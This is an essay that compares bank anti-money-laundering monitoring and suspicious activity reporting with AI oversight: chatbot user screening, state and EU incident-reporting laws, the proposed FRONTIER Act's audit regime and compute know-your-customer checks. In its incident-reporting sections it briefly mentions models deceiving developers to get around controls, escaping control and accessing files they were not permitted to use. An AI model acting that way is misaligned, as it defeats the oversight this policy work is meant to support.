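# What bank anti-money-laundering monitoring teaches about auditing AI companies

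## How banks screen customers and report suspicion

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules are laws that make banks and other firms identify their customers, watch their transactions and report suspicion to the state. Banks have to work with a broader definition of laundering than the everyday one of disguising criminal proceeds as honest money. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) notes that under the international standards almost any dealing with the proceeds of crime counts, however simple the transaction and whatever the customer intended. UN officials cited in the paper estimate that money laundering amounts to 2.1 to 4 percent of the world economy.

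Governments leave most of the monitoring for money laundering to banks, which pay for it themselves and report suspicious activity to a central government office. Inspectors then visit the banks to check that monitoring. Legislators have begun to ask for something similar from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. An AI company that screens its users is like a bank that screens its customers, and an auditor who checks an AI company is like an inspector or hired consultant who checks a bank.

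### From cash reports to suspicion

The American system began with the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress passed in 1970 to restrict laundering by organized criminals and tax evaders. Under the act, a bank must still file a report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not the bank suspects anything. The threshold has never changed, although the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look*, an analysis of filings up to 2014, estimated that $10,000 in 1970 was equivalent to more than $60,000 when it was published. Financial institutions filed 21.5 million of these cash reports in fiscal year 2025, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives them.

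In the 1990s banks also had to start filing suspicious activity reports (SARs), confidential reports that a firm makes when it suspects crime. Many other countries call them "suspicious transaction reports." The Bipartisan Policy Center's series of bank filings starts in 1996. A teller can fill in a cash report by looking at the amount, but a SAR requires someone at the bank to form an opinion about a customer. After the September 2001 attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act extended the duty to more kinds of business. Roughly 335,000 institutions and other filers, including casinos and money transmitters, now send reports of some kind to FinCEN.

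Other countries adopted similar rules, largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the body that sets the international standards. The G7 governments created it at their summit in July 1989, and it issued its first forty recommendations in April 1990. According to *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), FATF has no power to legislate, so its members (37 states in 2021, plus two regional organizations) write the recommendations into their own law, and FATF evaluates how well they have done so. Regional bodies modeled on FATF include more than 200 countries.

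Recommendation 10 requires a bank to check that a customer's transactions fit what it knows about that customer. Recommendation 20 requires it to report promptly when it suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds come from crime or are related to terrorism. Nobody has precisely defined suspicion. Redhead adds that banks are unsure what their software should look for, because the monitoring text is about consistency while the reporting text is about suspicion. In evaluations of 24 jurisdictions, he found that over 80 percent required reports based on suspicion, and nearly all the others used the looser word "unusual." Deadlines vary more widely. Australia and Russia allow three days, the United States, Canada and Mexico allow 30, and many countries only require the report "promptly" or "without delay."

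### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a man opens a business account for a one-van moving company in Ohio. The bank begins with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who he is and how risky he is, both before and during the relationship. He tells the bank he expects to take in about $12,000 a month, nearly all of it in card payments from local households. The bank uses answers like these to build a risk profile, which can be as crude as low, medium or high. It rates the moving company low. The profile often determines how soon anyone will look at the file again.

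For a year nothing happens. Then, in one week in March, the man deposits $9,400, $9,200 and $9,600 in cash on three different days at three different branches. The next morning he wires $27,500 to a trading company abroad. The bank files no cash report, because no single day's cash passed $10,000, and the wire goes through.

That night the wire reaches the bank's transaction monitoring system in a batch. This software scans transactions and raises alerts using rules or statistical models. Redhead found that monitoring nearly always happens after the event, on daily, weekly or monthly batches, although a few newer financial firms hold payments until the checks are complete. Most banks rely on rules, some of which flag odd patterns of deposits, withdrawals or transfers, while others flag heavy use of a particular service or links to high-risk customers and places. Banks commonly buy a standard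 system from a vendor and then set different dollar thresholds for different groups of customers. Some banks also compare customers' activity with their own past activity or with that of similar customers.

The rule the moving company triggers might flag three or more cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within seven days, followed by a transfer out of at least 80 percent of the total. Splitting up cash to stay below the reporting threshold is called "smurfing," and the U.S. Code (2020) prohibits it in its own right.

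Jensen and Iosifidis give the general form of this step. Let *x* be the recorded features of a transaction, and let *F(x)* be the probability that a transaction with those features should be reported. The system raises an alert whenever *F(x)* ≥ *ε*, where *ε* is a threshold that the bank chooses. A lower *ε* catches more transactions that should be reported, but it also gives staff more alerts to read. A fixed rule is a cruder version, an if-then statement that either triggers an alert or doesn't. *F* measures the probability that a transaction should be reported, not that it is criminal, and the bank seldom finds out whether a transaction was criminal.

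An alert is an item that software has flagged for a person to review. Big banks have up to three levels of reviewer, each more thorough than the last. The first analyst to open this alert has the risk profile, the account history and perhaps the results of a web search. The activity could be innocent. A landlord may have paid cash to have three houses cleared, and the company abroad may sell used trucks. Analysts close most alerts at this stage with a note. This analyst isn't satisfied, so she sends the case up to the officer who decides whether to file a report, rather than to the team that maintains the customer files.

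The officer files a report because the payment is not the sort this customer would normally make, and the bank has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. That is enough under the American rule, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, as *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. She doesn't have to conclude that the man is a launderer.

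Her SAR contains basic information about the client and the transaction, plus a short narrative from the bank's compliance staff. These are the usual contents, according to Brookings' *What the FinCEN leaks reveal about the ongoing war on dirty money*. By now the money has been gone for weeks. FATF's recommendation, as Redhead stresses, covers reporting suspicious transactions but not stopping them. In Britain, a bank that suspects a transaction can ask the authorities for a legal defense before it goes ahead, and they have seven working days to respond. They received 57,666 such requests in 2024–25, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), a newsletter item from a professional body for insolvency practitioners.

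The Ohio report goes to FinCEN, the American financial intelligence unit (FIU), which is the government body that receives these reports. US firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. The British FIU received 866,616 in the year to March 2025, about 85 percent of them from banks, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. That is roughly 13 reports per thousand people in Britain, close to the US rate of roughly 14.

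What happens next depends mostly on who searches the filings. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN gave law enforcement and other customers about 540 analytical reports of its own, far fewer than the number of filings. It also runs a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. Some federal agencies have built the data into their own systems, and searches of all kinds passed 63.9 million in the year. Perhaps nobody will ever search for the foreign trading company's name. But if a detective on a drug case does so fourteen months later, the search will bring up the SAR and, with it, a moving company in Ohio that the detective had never heard of.

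The British unit sorts reports a little more actively. Its staff identify the most sensitive ones and send them to the appropriate organizations, then give law enforcement access to most of the rest, according to the National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports*. On the same page, the agency warns firms not to expect routine updates; they may learn of an investigation only when the police come back with questions. Jensen and Iosifidis say that banks in general receive little feedback, so the officer in Ohio will probably never know whether she was right.

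An investigator who already has a suspect can also ask FinCEN to circulate the name to banks, which must check their records for it. Law enforcement agencies made 1,065 such requests in fiscal 2025 and got 64,259 positive responses.

### The law behind the decision to file

Several features of the law pushed that officer toward filing. One is the wording of the threshold. For transactions of $5,000 or more, the duty applies when a bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that something is wrong. The last phrase covers a bank that suspected nothing but should have, and the person who decides what it should have suspected may already know how the story ended. For some offenses even the dollar floor disappears. The manual that US inspectors use, in its chapter FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, lists crimes by a bank's own insiders as reportable in any amount.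 (FFIEC is the council through which the federal bank supervisors coordinate.)

A bank has 30 calendar days to file a report after first detecting facts that may justify one, or 60 if it has not yet identified a suspect. It can't extend these deadlines to settle doubts. If a laundering scheme is ongoing, the bank must telephone the police at once.

The federal rule in the eCFR shields a bank and its employees from liability to anyone for making a report, even if it turns out to be wrong, and for not telling the person it names. The shield covers voluntary reports, including those involving less than $5,000. According to a federal notice reprinted by vLex, the protection is meant to encourage reporting.

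Secrecy removes another possible check, because the man with the van will never get to contest what the bank wrote about him. No one at the bank may reveal that a SAR exists, even under subpoena; the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN. The bank can still ask him about the wire. In September 2026 FinCEN and other US regulators confirmed that banks may discuss possible fraud with customers who are the subject of a SAR, as long as they don't reveal the report, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*. In Britain "tipping off" is a criminal offense, though prosecutors seldom charge anyone with it. *POCA Advisory Issue 3* (Clare and Clifford, 2026) describes a case that reached the Court of Appeal that year as a rare example.

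A bank risks far more by failing to report a suspicious client than by filing a needless report. American law provides civil and criminal penalties for breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act. In Britain, an individual who fails to report when the law requires it faces up to five years in prison, while a valid report may give the person who makes it a defense against a money laundering charge. According to Brookings, a bank gets into serious trouble if it stays silent about a client who is later caught laundering, but suffers no repercussions for a false alarm. This slightly overstates the difference, since every report takes staff time.

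### Who answers to whom

Four parties keep the system going, and each has its own reasons to care about different things.

A bank earns money from its customers but not from reporting them, even when a SAR helps convict a trafficker. Failing to file a SAR can be ruinous. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in three cases, against TD Bank, the cash carrier Brink's and a casino. Inside a large bank, the compliance department writes the procedures, the business staff apply them and internal auditors check both. Redhead describes compliance teams as caught between managers who want to hold costs down and regulators who want every risk covered.

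The FIU wants reports that investigators can use, but it doesn't pay the banks' costs of producing them. Brookings estimated that FinCEN had only about 300 staff in 2020. One of FinCEN's published performance measures is a satisfaction survey of people who search its database, which about 1,400 of them completed in fiscal 2025. Unusually for an FIU, FinCEN also has overall authority to enforce the Bank Secrecy Act, so it can fine a bank for not sending it reports.

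It leaves most inspections to the supervisors, the agencies that license and inspect banks. Supervisors employ examiners to do this work, some of whom are based permanently inside the largest banks. Wolters Kluwer's *Source of the rules* shows how a bank's charter determines its supervisor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency inspects national banks, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation divide the state-chartered ones, and credit unions have their own agency. Each agency has its own, nearly identical version of the SAR rule. An examiner can demand the documents behind any report. If a scandal breaks at a bank that passed its last inspection, people will ask the supervisor why it passed, but they are much less likely to ask about a thousand pointless reports from another bank.

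Outside reviewers have the least public role. US law requires every bank to have its AML program independently tested, either by its internal auditors or by an outside firm. After a serious failure, a regulator may also order the bank to hire a consultant to review old transactions or oversee the fixes. A reviewer that misses something can lose its reputation, but because the bank normally pays the fee, it can also lose the client by finding too much.

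## Which AI reporting and audit duties resemble the banks' duties

Four arrangements in AI resemble some part of the banks' work. AI companies screen what their users write and refer a few of those users to the police. Frontier developers report serious accidents involving their own models to a government office. Outside bodies audit those developers. Companies that rent out computing power may have to check who is renting it.

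Several places already require incident reporting by law. The audit terms in the table come from the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess the biggest developers. The terms for computing providers come from a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

| Arrangement | Who checks whom | Who receives the report | Deadline | Penalty for silence | Penalty for excess |
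|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank SARs, for comparison | Bank checks customers | FIU | 30 days in the US, or 60 with no suspect | Fines and prosecution | None; the law shields the bank |
| Police referrals | AI company checks users | Police, if the company chooses | None in US federal law for most threats | No specific fine; lawsuits possible | No specific fine; privacy suits possible |
| Critical safety incidents | Developer checks its own models | A state agency, or the EU's AI Office | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, "without undue delay" in the EU | Up to $1 million in California, $3 million for repeat violations in New York, 3 percent of turnover or €15 million in the EU | None for an honest report |
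| Audits (FRONTIER Act) | Licensed IVO checks developer | Commerce Department and the developer | At least every six months; 72 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk | The IVO can lose its license | None for an honest report |
| Checks by computing providers (2024 proposal) | Cloud company checks foreign customers | Commerce Department | 15 days | Fines and prosecution | None |

### Screening users

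An AI company most resembles a bank when it screens its users. Software flags a conversation, an employee reads it, and someone decides whether to tell the authorities. OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* described such a process for users who seemed to be planning to harm others. A small team reviewed their conversations and could ban accounts. If the reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company might refer the case to the police. At the time, it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

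For most threats, US federal law requires none of this. Online services must report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it, but the statute does not require them to search for it. Canada has been considering a bill on the subject since the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

The bank officer in Ohio had a legal standard to apply and a central office to report to, whereas an AI company applies its own standard and has to work out which police force to call. No equivalent of an FIU collects referrals from different AI companies, so nobody can see when two companies have reported the same person.

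The AI company also lacks the legal protection that a bank has when it reports a customer. The Stored Communications Act lets the services it covers give the police a user's messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but otherwise generally forbids them to volunteer the messages. It is unclear whether the act covers chatbots. An AI company that reports too freely therefore runs some legal risk, while a bank runs almost none.

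### Reporting accidents with models

California was the first state to make frontier developers report accidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed its law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two bills. The vetoed bill required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and it set penalties for repeat offenses at up to 30 percent of the cost of computing. SB 53 allows 15 days for incident reports and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

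The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours, according to a comparison of the state laws by the accounting firm KPMG. Critical safety incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) that results in death or injury, a catastrophe the model helped to cause, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. None of these covers a user who tells the model about a plan to shoot someone.

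New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. Legislators then amended it to match California's SB 53 more closely, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dates the signing of that amendment to March 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's, giving developers 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Repeat violations can cost $3 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the reports will go to the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the same agency that supervises New York's banks and has fined several of them over their AML programs.

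Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which its emergency management and homeland security agency administers in consultation with the attorney general. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) approves of the general direction in all three states. It argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, so lawmakers should start by requiring transparency. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats as signs of an emerging consensus. However, the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and KPMG considered it unclear whether the three laws would be challenged under a presidential order on the subject.

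The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of incident than California's law. Article 55 requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay." A single death can be a serious incident, even if the AI led to it only indirectly, and so can a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot might therefore be reportable under the EU act, though it would not be under California's law. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The duty to report has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026.

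A SAR describes somebody else's conduct, whereas all these reports describe the developer's own model and perhaps the developer's own mistake. A bank loses little by filing a needless SAR, but a developer that files an incident report may bring an investigation on itself. The nearest equivalent to an incident report in banking is a rule that US supervisors issued in 2021, which gives banks 36 hours to tell their supervisor about a serious computer failure or breach.

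### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would put incident reports and audits under one federal official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive the reports, write the detailed rules and license the IVOs. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was among the five original cosponsors.

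A company's duties would grow with its size, and each tier would also carry the duties of the tiers below it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out these tiers:

| Tier | Size | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
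| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO |

The Under Secretary would have to review these thresholds at least every two years, taking inflation into account, so inflation should erode them less than it has eroded the cash threshold in the Bank Secrecy Act. But the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds, not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover those models.

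**Incident reports.** As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This standard requires more evidence than the "reason to suspect" that triggers a bank's report. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police within 24 hours.

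The bill's definition of an incident is broader than California's in one respect. It covers any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and any "loss of control" of the model. Because the bill doesn't define "loss of control", one company might report every test model that accessed files it wasn't permitted to use, while another might report only what looked like an escape.

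A developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation, so failing to report for a year could cost up to $365 million. The bill sets no penalty for reporting too much, but it requires the Under Secretary to review every incident report a developer submits. FinCEN could hardly do that with 4.8 million SARs, but a few dozen companies might produce few enough reports for a small staff to read.

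**Audits.** The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. One is an annual audit of large developers, in which the auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed its own published safety framework. This audit resembles the independent test of a bank's AML program. The auditor may see unredacted records, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

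An IVO has the harder task of judging whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. There is no agreed method for weighing such a risk against benefits such as faster drug discovery. Each IVO would have to propose its own methods and get the Under Secretary's approval for them before receiving a license.

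The IVO has features of both a bank examiner and a hired consultant. The developer retains it, but the IVO sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask it to soften a finished report before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days after receiving a report to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.

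If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for example because it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary may then suspend the model with a provisional order, without warning the developer first if there is no time. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully faces up to ten years in prison.

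An IVO that misses such a danger risks its license, because the Under Secretary's rules would have to provide for revocation when models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safe. An IVO would be exempt if it identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and can show that the developer failed to carry it out. But injured people could rarely sue an IVO, because the bill grants licensed IVOs immunity except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO may not knowingly make a material misrepresentation, but it faces no penalty for an honest warning that proves groundless.

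The bill's sponsors emphasize uniformity as well as safety. Rep. Jay Obernolte argued in a statement that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road." It would do this partly by overriding state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the laws targeted. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI.

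This override was already contentious in the bill's predecessor, a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a much broader text that also dealt with matters like workforce training. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have blocked state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill's override has no expiry date, but the bill covers fewer subjects, which won over some skeptics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still wanted changes.

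The FRONTIER Act remains a proposal. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again.

### The draft Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a different bill, which the AI developer Anthropic had been showing privately to congressional offices. Its threshold for catastrophe is nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological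 weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act's list of dangers is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

The two texts differ more over the auditors. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), so they could not lose one for missing a serious problem. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, a condition the FRONTIER Act also sets for its annual auditors.

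Both bills set a 72-hour deadline for reporting an imminent danger, but the 72 hours begin at different points. Under the FRONTIER Act, they begin when the IVO determines that the danger exists. Under the Anthropic draft, they begin when the evaluator completes its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Read literally, the draft would let an evaluator who found something alarming in the second week of a two-month review wait until the review was over to report it.

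Anthropic's draft would also give the government less power to act on such a report. Stanciuc reported that the government would have to persuade a court that the risk was imminent, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision afterward.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than under current law, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules later. A milder form of the first objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would make the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

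Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that lawmakers had asked to see the ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this defense and rejected it, arguing that circulating a bill amounts to asking for what is in it, and that the draft therefore showed what Anthropic was willing to accept. The company conceded that the clause overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it.

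### Checking who rents the chips

Proposals to borrow from bank law predate all of these bills. In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which proposed KYC checks for cloud companies. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and many developers rent them from cloud companies. Under the proposal, the US government would set a threshold of computing power, adjustable over time, above which a cloud company would have to verify its customer, keep records and report high-risk cases. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment but a manufacturer can't recall a chip it has shipped. De Mello Barreto also drew on bank law in writing about AI in March 2025.

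The Commerce Department proposed a version of this in January 2024. Its rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to report within 15 days when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later. The FRONTIER Act puts no duties on cloud companies.

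Of the four arrangements, this one may resemble the banks' duties most closely. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, much as a bank can see the size and date of a wire, but neither can easily see the customer's purpose. A cloud company would have far fewer cases to examine, because few customers can afford to train a frontier model. A customer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting the work among several providers, much as money launderers split cash deposits (smurfing). Splitting a training run is harder, because chips in different data centers have to exchange data constantly during training.

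### Where the comparison weakens

The bank comparison fits best where a company has many customers and no auditor or examiner is involved. It fits audits of AI developers much less well. A large bank monitors millions of people, while Franklin described the FRONTIER Act as covering only a "handful of companies," so their auditors will not have to clear a backlog of a hundred thousand alerts.

Small numbers also make it impossible to tell from results whether the auditors are any good. A bank can at least have a second analyst recheck a thousand closed alerts. Suppose an IVO reports on each of five very large developers twice a year for a decade, all 100 reports are favorable, and no catastrophe occurs. If each favorable report had an independent probability *p* of leading to disaster, the chance of no disaster in ten years would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches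 about 3 percent. So a perfect record would still be compatible with a disaster after roughly one favorable report in 34, and an IVO that approved everything without reading it could have the same record.

Auditors also have little history to work from. Banks know to look for cash deposits just under $10,000 because launderers have made them for decades. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and the first one may not look like anything an auditor has tested for. Records of smaller incidents would help, which is a good argument for the FRONTIER Act's broad definition of an incident. For example, auditors could learn something about how thieves get in from a theft of model weights that hurts nobody, before a harmful theft occurs.

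Mistakes could also do more harm in AI auditing than in bank monitoring. If a bank overlooks one launderer, the damage is limited and other banks may catch him, whereas a single catastrophe that an AI auditor misses could kill thousands of people. It is therefore reasonable to accept a higher proportion of false alarms from an AI auditor than from a bank's software, especially with so few AI companies to audit. But each false alarm could also do far more harm, because an emergency order might take a model away from everyone who uses it.

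When an AI company monitors its users, the numbers again resemble a bank's, but the material is more intimate. The bank in Ohio knew how much a man deposited and where he sent the money. A man may tell a chatbot about his illness, his marriage and his private thoughts. Payments also record what a customer has done, whereas a violent chat may reflect a plan, a short story or a bad mood, and a reviewer has to guess which. An AI company has one advantage over a bank that checks payments afterward, because it can refuse to answer a dangerous question.

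American courts have long accepted that banks can share information about their customers. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), a case about records kept under the Bank Secrecy Act, the Supreme Court held that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to extend that reasoning to a phone company's records of where a customer had been because they revealed too much about his life, and chat logs usually reveal more than location records do.

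## Why screening systems mostly flag innocent activity

Most people whose payments or chats a company screens have done nothing wrong. There are so many of them that even an accurate screen can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. Better software helps, but banks have had trouble building it because they seldom learn which alerts were right.

### How a bank sets its rules

The rule that flagged the moving company in Ohio applies when a customer makes three cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within seven days and sends on at least 80 percent of the money. The $10,000 comes from the law, but someone at the bank had to choose the other four numbers. Redhead, who conducted 63 interviews in 2020, found that banks base their rules partly on assessments of their own risks and partly on "industry lore" about how criminals move money.

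In banking, a detection scenario is a set of rules together with its thresholds and the customer groups, or segments, it applies to. Segments let a bank treat different kinds of customers differently. A restaurant that deposits $9,000 in cash three times a week is probably just busy, so a bank might set a rule to trigger after more deposits for restaurants than for moving companies.

Before switching a scenario on, the bank runs it on old transactions to see how many alerts it would have raised. Staff then retune it every year, half-year or quarter, increasingly by comparing cases just above a threshold with cases just below it. Suppose the bank wants to check the 80 percent figure in the Ohio rule. Analysts take 200 alerts in which the customer sent on 80 to 85 percent of the cash ("above the line"), and 200 cases that raised no alert because the customer sent on only 75 to 80 percent ("below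 the line"). They investigate all 400 as ordinary alerts. If several cases below the line should be reported, the bank should lower the threshold. If nearly everything above the line is harmless, it can raise the threshold to save its analysts work.

If the analysts find nothing to report in a random sample of 200 cases below the line, the true share of reportable cases could still be about 1.5 percent. At that rate, a sample of 200 would contain none about one time in 20. In a band of 40,000 such cases, that would mean 600 missed reports. The test also can't find launderers whose transactions stay far from all of the bank's thresholds.

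Nobody can tell a bank that its settings are correct. One specialist told Redhead that choosing them felt like "a shot in the dark." American banks tend to run many scenarios with wide settings, while Swiss banks look for fewer things. Some banks hardly adjust their settings at all. Singapore's regulator found that many banks had no schedule for reviewing them, and a software vendor described visiting mid-sized firms that had assumed the factory settings were all they needed. Even diligent banks are slow to change their settings. Specialists said they could test a change within a month, but that getting it approved across a large bank could take two or three more.

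Redhead thinks the many false positives come mainly from the difficulty of the task, rather than from neglect. If a bank describes launderers loosely, the description also fits many honest customers, but a precise description misses most launderers. Criminals may also spread their activity over several banks, so each bank sees only part of it.

### The arithmetic of rare crimes

Three numbers determine how many of the flagged customers are criminals:

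- *b*, the base rate, is the share of all customers who are criminals.
- *d*, the detection rate, is the share of criminals whom the software flags.
- *f*, the false-positive rate, is the share of innocent customers whom the software flags.

Criminals whom the software flags make up *b* × *d* of all customers, and innocent people whom it flags make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision, the share of flagged customers who are criminals, is therefore

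precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Over a year, its software flags 80 percent of the launderers and 2 percent of everyone else. That is 800 launderers and 19,980 innocent customers. The software's precision, the share of flagged customers who are launderers, is 800 / 20,780, or 3.8 percent, which is about one in 26.

Even if the software flagged all 1,000 launderers, precision would rise only to 4.8 percent. Halving the false-positive rate to 1 percent instead would raise precision to 7.4 percent, but most flagged customers would still be innocent. For half of the flagged customers to be launderers, the software could flag no more than about one in 1,250 innocent customers.

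Precision also depends heavily on how many customers are launderers, which no bank knows. If 10,000 of the million customers were launderers, the same software would have a precision of 29 percent. A bank with few good alerts may therefore have bad software or just few launderers among its customers.

Banks use "false positive rate" for a different quantity, the share of *alerts* that their analysts dismiss. In the example, the software wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent customers, yet 96 percent of the customers it flags are innocent. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 2 percent while the bank's analysts complain about a rate of 96 percent.

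### What banks have measured

Banks publish little about their alerts. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions about the previous year. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one SAR for every 25 alerts. The ratio only roughly shows how many alerts led to a report, because one SAR can cover several alerts and some SARs begin with an employee's suspicion rather than an alert.

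Redhead's interviewees gave similar numbers. Most said that 2 to 10 percent of alerts led to a report, and that this had hardly changed in decades, though two had seen rates of 20 to 30 percent. He also cites a 2018 survey by the accounting firm EY, in which the rate varied greatly by type of business:

| Business | Share of alerts that led to a report |
|---|---|
| Retail banking | 14% |
| Corporate banking | 5% |
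| Wealth management | 1% |
| Capital markets | 0.2% |

Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60 percent of alerts raised by the bank's front-office employees led to reports, a much higher share than for rule-based alerts. An employee who thinks a customer is behaving strangely can consider innocent explanations before raising an alert, a step that automated rules lack. But employees see only a small fraction of transactions, so a bank that relied on them alone would probably miss a great deal.

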